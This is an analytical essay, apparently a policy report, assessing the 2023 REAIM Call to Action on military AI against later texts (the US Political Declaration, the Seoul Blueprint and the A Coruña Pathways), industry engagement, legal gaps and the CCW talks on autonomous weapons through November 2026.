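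Under resolution 80/58, states met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for "informal exchanges" that were also open to companies, academics and civil society. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Participants reached no consensus on what to do, but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

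On 30 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour, the South Korean government reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue", with meetings in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. The separate CCW talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to continue them.

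Paragraphs 16, 17 and 24 ask for continued discussion among many kinds of participant. By that standard the Call has succeeded, because the discussion now involves far more governments than it did in 2023. But voting for a meeting is much easier than accepting a limit. SIPRI's essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (26 November 2026) points out that states have yet to agree, in either the UN or the REAIM process, on what policy outcomes they want. States are due to discuss those outcomes at the Geneva meetings, four and five years after the Call.

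### What researchers have produced

Paragraph 21 specifically mentions human-machine teaming, and researchers have published a good deal on it since 2023, including the experiments with West Point cadets and simulated drones described earlier. They would probably have done much of this work without the Call, because automation bias was an established subject long before it and the Call provided no research funding.

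The most direct response to paragraph 22, on practical solutions, is the work of the Global Commission that the Dutch government announced at the first summit. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025, and South Korea used a UN Security Council debate to launch it. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, the think tank that published the report, also presented it at an event alongside the First Committee's session and said it hoped the report would provide a solid basis for further dialogue.

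The report has had some influence on governments. The 40 governments that support the Pathways "take note" of the report in that text, which in diplomatic language falls short of agreeing with it. But they also use its title when they recommend that states and companies develop a "responsible by design" approach, in which responsibility is part of a system's planning from the start until its retirement.

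### Have companies shared their practices?

It is hard to find evidence that paragraph 23 has changed how military AI suppliers behave. The governments that endorsed the Pathways thought that many companies needed to hear about the Call and its successors. Three years after the Call asked industry for help, these governments promised to "raise awareness" of the texts in their own industries.

The nearest thing to an industry standard is the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a project of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. It is meant as a practical, voluntary guideline for companies. UNIDIR put up a page about the framework in January 2026 but was still developing it in October. That month UNIDIR planned consultations with defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors, according to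 the Associated Press report in ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

It makes sense to involve companies because, as Khotcholava (2026) argues in the UNIDIR paper *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, they make many of the choices that determine how a system behaves long before an army deploys it. A rule about explaining target recommendations, for instance, is of little use if the supplier's software can't produce explanations. UNIDIR's framework could make the vague request in paragraph 23 specific enough for a buyer to check. It would still be voluntary, so a company under commercial pressure could ignore it unless governments wrote its terms into their contracts.

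SIPRI took a similar approach in September, when it hosted a closed meeting of defence and foreign ministries, companies and academics on how to consider international humanitarian law when designing and buying military AI (SIPRI, 2026). Closed meetings may help companies speak more openly, but outsiders can't tell what the companies disclose.

In SIPRI's November essay, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun warn that companies that help governments understand military AI may gain undue influence over the resulting policies and standards, which is a form of regulatory capture. The endorsers of the Call did not mention this danger. States have insisted that decisions should remain theirs alone. Blanchard and Bruun reply that, besides formal control, officials need enough knowledge to set the terms on which companies take part and to judge the advice they receive.

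This complicates Teeratanabodee's proposal to bring companies into the drafting. A company may know best whether a testing requirement is feasible and also gain the most from calling it impossible. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing companies' comments on a draft and by giving independent engineers and civil society the same access to the drafting.

Funding can create a similar problem. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (2025), a road map for future policy, lists Microsoft among the supporters of the institute's Security and Technology Programme, along with seven governments, including those of the Netherlands and South Korea. The disclosure isn't evidence that Microsoft influenced the road map, but it lets readers consider whether the company did. The Call doesn't ask companies to disclose their interests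 when they join the dialogue.

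## What did it leave out, and how much does that matter?

The REAIM Call to Action has no paragraph on autonomous weapons. The word "weapon" does not appear in it, and neither do "autonomous", "nuclear", "humanitarian" or "prohibit". A check of the preamble and all 25 paragraphs confirms these gaps:

- The endorsers do not rule out or restrict any use of military AI.
- They set no standard of human control. Paragraph 12 has the phrase "human oversight", but no minimum.
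- They make no request about nuclear weapons.
- They refer to "international legal obligations" (preamble) and "international law" (paragraphs 10 and 17), but never by name to international humanitarian law or human rights law.
- They do not ask states to review whether a new AI weapon would be lawful. The "testing and assurance" in paragraph 8 concerns whether a system works.
- They do not define AI.
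- They set up no reporting, monitoring or enforcement.

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem. International humanitarian law binds armies whether or not a summit statement mentions it. A definition of AI might have done harm, because a government could have argued that the definition did not cover its targeting software.

The Call to Action also doesn't ask for legal reviews, which is harder to excuse. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. But the United States has never ratified the protocol, and it is unclear whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets. The endorsers could have promised to review both new weapons and this kind of software.

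Including humanitarian law and legal reviews in the Call would have required China and the United States to accept little that was new. Both belong to the CCW, whose 2019 guiding principles already affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states must assess whether new weapons are lawful. The wish for a long list of endorsers may explain why the Call has no ban, but it doesn't explain why the Call leaves out these two points, unless some government objected to extending them from weapons to all military AI.

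### The American text of the same day

The United States showed at the same summit that a non-binding text could be more specific. Its Political Declaration had twelve guidelines, listed in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Under them, states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within the law. Senior officials should oversee every "high-consequence" application, including weapons, and operators should be able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

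The State Department then revised the text, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new version. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) sets it out with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped to develop the revised text.

| Subject | Call to Action | Declaration, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 |
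|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Not named | Named | Named |
| Legal reviews | None | Yes, as an example of "effective steps" | Yes, as an example of "appropriate steps" |
| Senior oversight of high-consequence uses | None | Yes | Yes |
| Human role | "Human oversight" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" and "context-informed judgments" |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Human control and involvement | None |
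| Publicity | None | Publish principles | Release "appropriate information" on implementation |
| Ban on any autonomous weapon | None | None | None |

The November version drops the nuclear guideline and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Steene and Jenks do not explain either change. It adds a promise to release information about implementation. Both versions committed endorsing states to apply the guidelines when developing or deploying military AI, whereas the 57 endorsers of the Call made no comparable commitment.

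The American text also has weaknesses. It calls for auditable development methods, but as Steene and Jenks note, only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit them. Sterling reported that Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define "appropriate" levels of human judgment. The revision removed the phrase instead. The same challenge applies to paragraph 12 of the Call, which asks for "appropriate safeguards and human oversight".

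By March 2024 the Declaration had 54 endorsers, who planned three working groups at their first plenary meeting, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The number reached 58 that November, but Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. The Declaration was more exact than the Call to Action, but the work under it depended on one government's interest. REAIM, which has had a different host for each summit, has continued.

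### Can states do anything they call responsible?

Dorsey objects that states can do as they see fit. This is nearly right in that the Call adds almost no limits to existing law, but it goes too far as a statement about the law itself, because a deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime whatever software the attacker uses.

The Call adds a little to the law, mainly on training and accountability. Suppose an army buys a drone that selects and attacks people by itself within an area the army has chosen. The army can claim to respect all 25 paragraphs if it trains its operators, names a commander who answers for the strikes and describes its oversight as appropriate. It would have more trouble making that claim if its operators did not understand the drone (paragraph 13) or if nobody had to answer for the results (paragraph 6), though the law might allow either.

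Dorsey also wanted an enforcement mechanism, but political statements hardly ever have one. The lack of public reporting is a fairer criticism. The November version of the American declaration provides for it, at least on paper, which suggests that the Call could have included some reporting without becoming a treaty.

Sterling also reported that human rights experts and academics complained that the statement failed to address the risk of AI escalating a conflict. The preamble mentions that risk, but none of the numbered paragraphs contains a measure against it. The endorsers could have proposed one without restricting any weapon. For example, rival armed forces could agree on a hotline for checking whether a drone crossed a border by mistake.

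### Which gaps the later summits filled

The REAIM (2024) *Blueprint for Action*, from Seoul, and the REAIM *Pathways to Action*, from A Coruña, build on the Call. Their wording shows which of its omissions governments found easy to correct.

| Subject | Call (2023) | Blueprint (2024) | Pathways (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian and human rights law | Neither named | Both named (7) | Both named (8) |
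| Legal reviews | None | "Encourage the development of effective legal review procedures" (11) | "Conduct legal reviews" of AI-enabled weapons (16) |
| Accountability | "Work to ensure" that humans remain accountable (6) | Can "never be transferred to machines" (9c) | Avoid "accountability gaps" (10) and keep audit trails (18) |
| Human control | "Human oversight" (12) | "Human judgement and control over the use of force" (9e) | Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement (12) |
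| Escalation | A concern in the preamble | "Appropriate risk reduction measures" (11) | Consider "crisis-communication arrangements" (23d) |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Human control and involvement (5) | None |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | None | None, but mentions the CCW group (19) | None, but mentions the CCW group (3) |

The legal gaps closed first, which fits the view that they were never very controversial. The Pathways also has the most practical measures, but its endorsers only "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take them (7), including to "conduct legal reviews".

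The Pathways is in some ways weaker than the Blueprint on human control. Paragraph 12 lists factors that should determine how far people are involved, such as the system's function and its users' training and fatigue. This list is more useful to a commander than the word "appropriate" alone, but it sets no minimum level of human involvement. The Pathways also drops the Blueprint's phrase about control over the use of force.

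The American declaration of February 2023 called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Americans had dropped this wording by that November. It returned in the Blueprint in Seoul but was missing again from the Pathways in A Coruña. Just Security reports that it was China's main reason for rejecting the Blueprint. The organisers may have left it out of the Pathways to win China back, but China did not endorse the Pathways either.

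The Pathways refers to the principles of the two earlier texts (7), which would include this one, but a government that endorses a general reference has promised less than one that endorses the sentence itself. Nuclear-armed states showed little sign of wanting to go further elsewhere, and none of them supported a UN resolution that Mexico introduced in October 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. This gap, which REAIM's endorsers closed and then reopened, is probably the one with the worst possible consequences, since a mistake could kill millions of people.

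Neither later text limits autonomous weapons. The Blueprint lists "AI-enabled weapons" among the uses that deserve "particular policy attention" (4), but does not specify what that attention should lead to. Before the A Coruña text appeared, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, pointed out that neither the Call to Action nor the Blueprint had even advised that new legal safeguards were necessary.

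### Did the Call get in the way of a treaty?

The Stop Killer Robots coalition had made a more serious charge in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), arguing that both the Call and the American Declaration resisted growing momentum towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. It also accused the United States of retreating from its own position. In UN talks, the Americans and five allies had accepted that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited, but the Declaration contained no prohibition.

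Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, also published on the website of the AutoNorms research project, suggests how this could happen. Because nobody has settled what "responsible AI" means, each government can define it to suit itself. It can then publish a voluntary code and appear to act while putting off binding rules. The phrase also encourages officials to divide states into responsible and irresponsible ones, which makes common rules harder to agree. The contribution does concede that political declarations could be a good first step in broadening the debate beyond futuristic weapons.

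The main reply is that the CCW was already discussing autonomous weapons, and the Dutch ministers wanted to keep that discussion there. Military AI is also much broader than weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, lists intelligence, logistics, planning and surveillance among its other uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of these uses, including the use of decision-support systems to propose targets to a human.

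This explains why the Call has no ban, but not why it never mentions the subject. The Blueprint and the Pathways each acknowledge the CCW talks in a single paragraph. Any government that did not want a treaty also had reason to favor a forum where it could block one.

In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, Lauren Kahn, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defended the American declaration as a practical path towards binding agreement, made up of "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". The American process stopped in 2025 and has not led to a binding agreement.

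There is little evidence, though, that the voluntary texts drew support away from a treaty. A week after the summit in The Hague, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The region has 33 states, so Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador must have joined the communiqué shortly after endorsing the Call. Andorra, Portugal and Spain backed the communiqué in March.

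The United States also kept its position at the CCW, where it and six other states proposed draft articles covering prohibited weapons in May 2023, although these mostly restated existing law. Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, agreed in 2024 to help chair the working groups under the American declaration. This makes it less likely that Austria stayed off the Call's list simply because it disliked voluntary texts.

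Support for new rules clearly did not collapse after REAIM, though it might have grown faster without it. Stop Killer Robots counted over 80 states in favour of negotiating new rules in February 2023. By November 2026 around 100 backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The two counts may not measure quite the same thing.

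The AutoNorms argument is more convincing on vagueness than on blocked treaties. At the 2023 summit Petter Bedoire, the chief technology officer of the arms company Saab, said that humanitarian law was "not precise enough" and that governments should give more guidance on responsibility. A supplier cannot work out what its software must do from the word "responsible".

### The treaty talks from 2023 to 2026

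In July 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Later that year the CCW's members gave their expert group a more cautious task, to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, came from the Netherlands, which had kept autonomous weapons out of the Call but did work on them in the CCW, the forum it preferred.

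The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. By December 2025 it had a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft grew from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026.

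The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting, and the transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a description of the weapons, measures to reduce risk, and a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. No REAIM text includes such a requirement for autonomous weapons.

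Governments that accepted the report disagree about how much this requirement changes. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards (United Nations). Russia said that states should decide for themselves what forms control takes, and saw no convincing case for further restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental last-minute changes and that "important paragraphs" had been removed.

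Support in the UN General Assembly remained broad. In 2025, 156 states in its First Committee backed a resolution calling on the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In autumn 2026 the number was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Voting for such a resolution does not commit a state to joining a treaty, but the votes show that the difficulty in Geneva was not a lack of states willing to proceed.

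The CCW's review conference met from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. A majority had supported talks on a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

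Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies report the same result. States will try to produce an instrument by 2028 but have not decided whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called this a significant achievement, though Nakamitsu acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

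The mandate commits states to work on a text, which is more than they had before. But Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding rules, and any one of them can block the instrument or insist that it stay voluntary. It is hard to blame the Call for this, since Russia never endorsed it and the American government had largely stopped using the language of responsible AI by then. Still, the outcome weakens the defence that the Call could safely leave autonomous weapons to the CCW.

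Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the CCW, in the General Assembly or at a separate conference, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would no longer need Russia's or America's consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.
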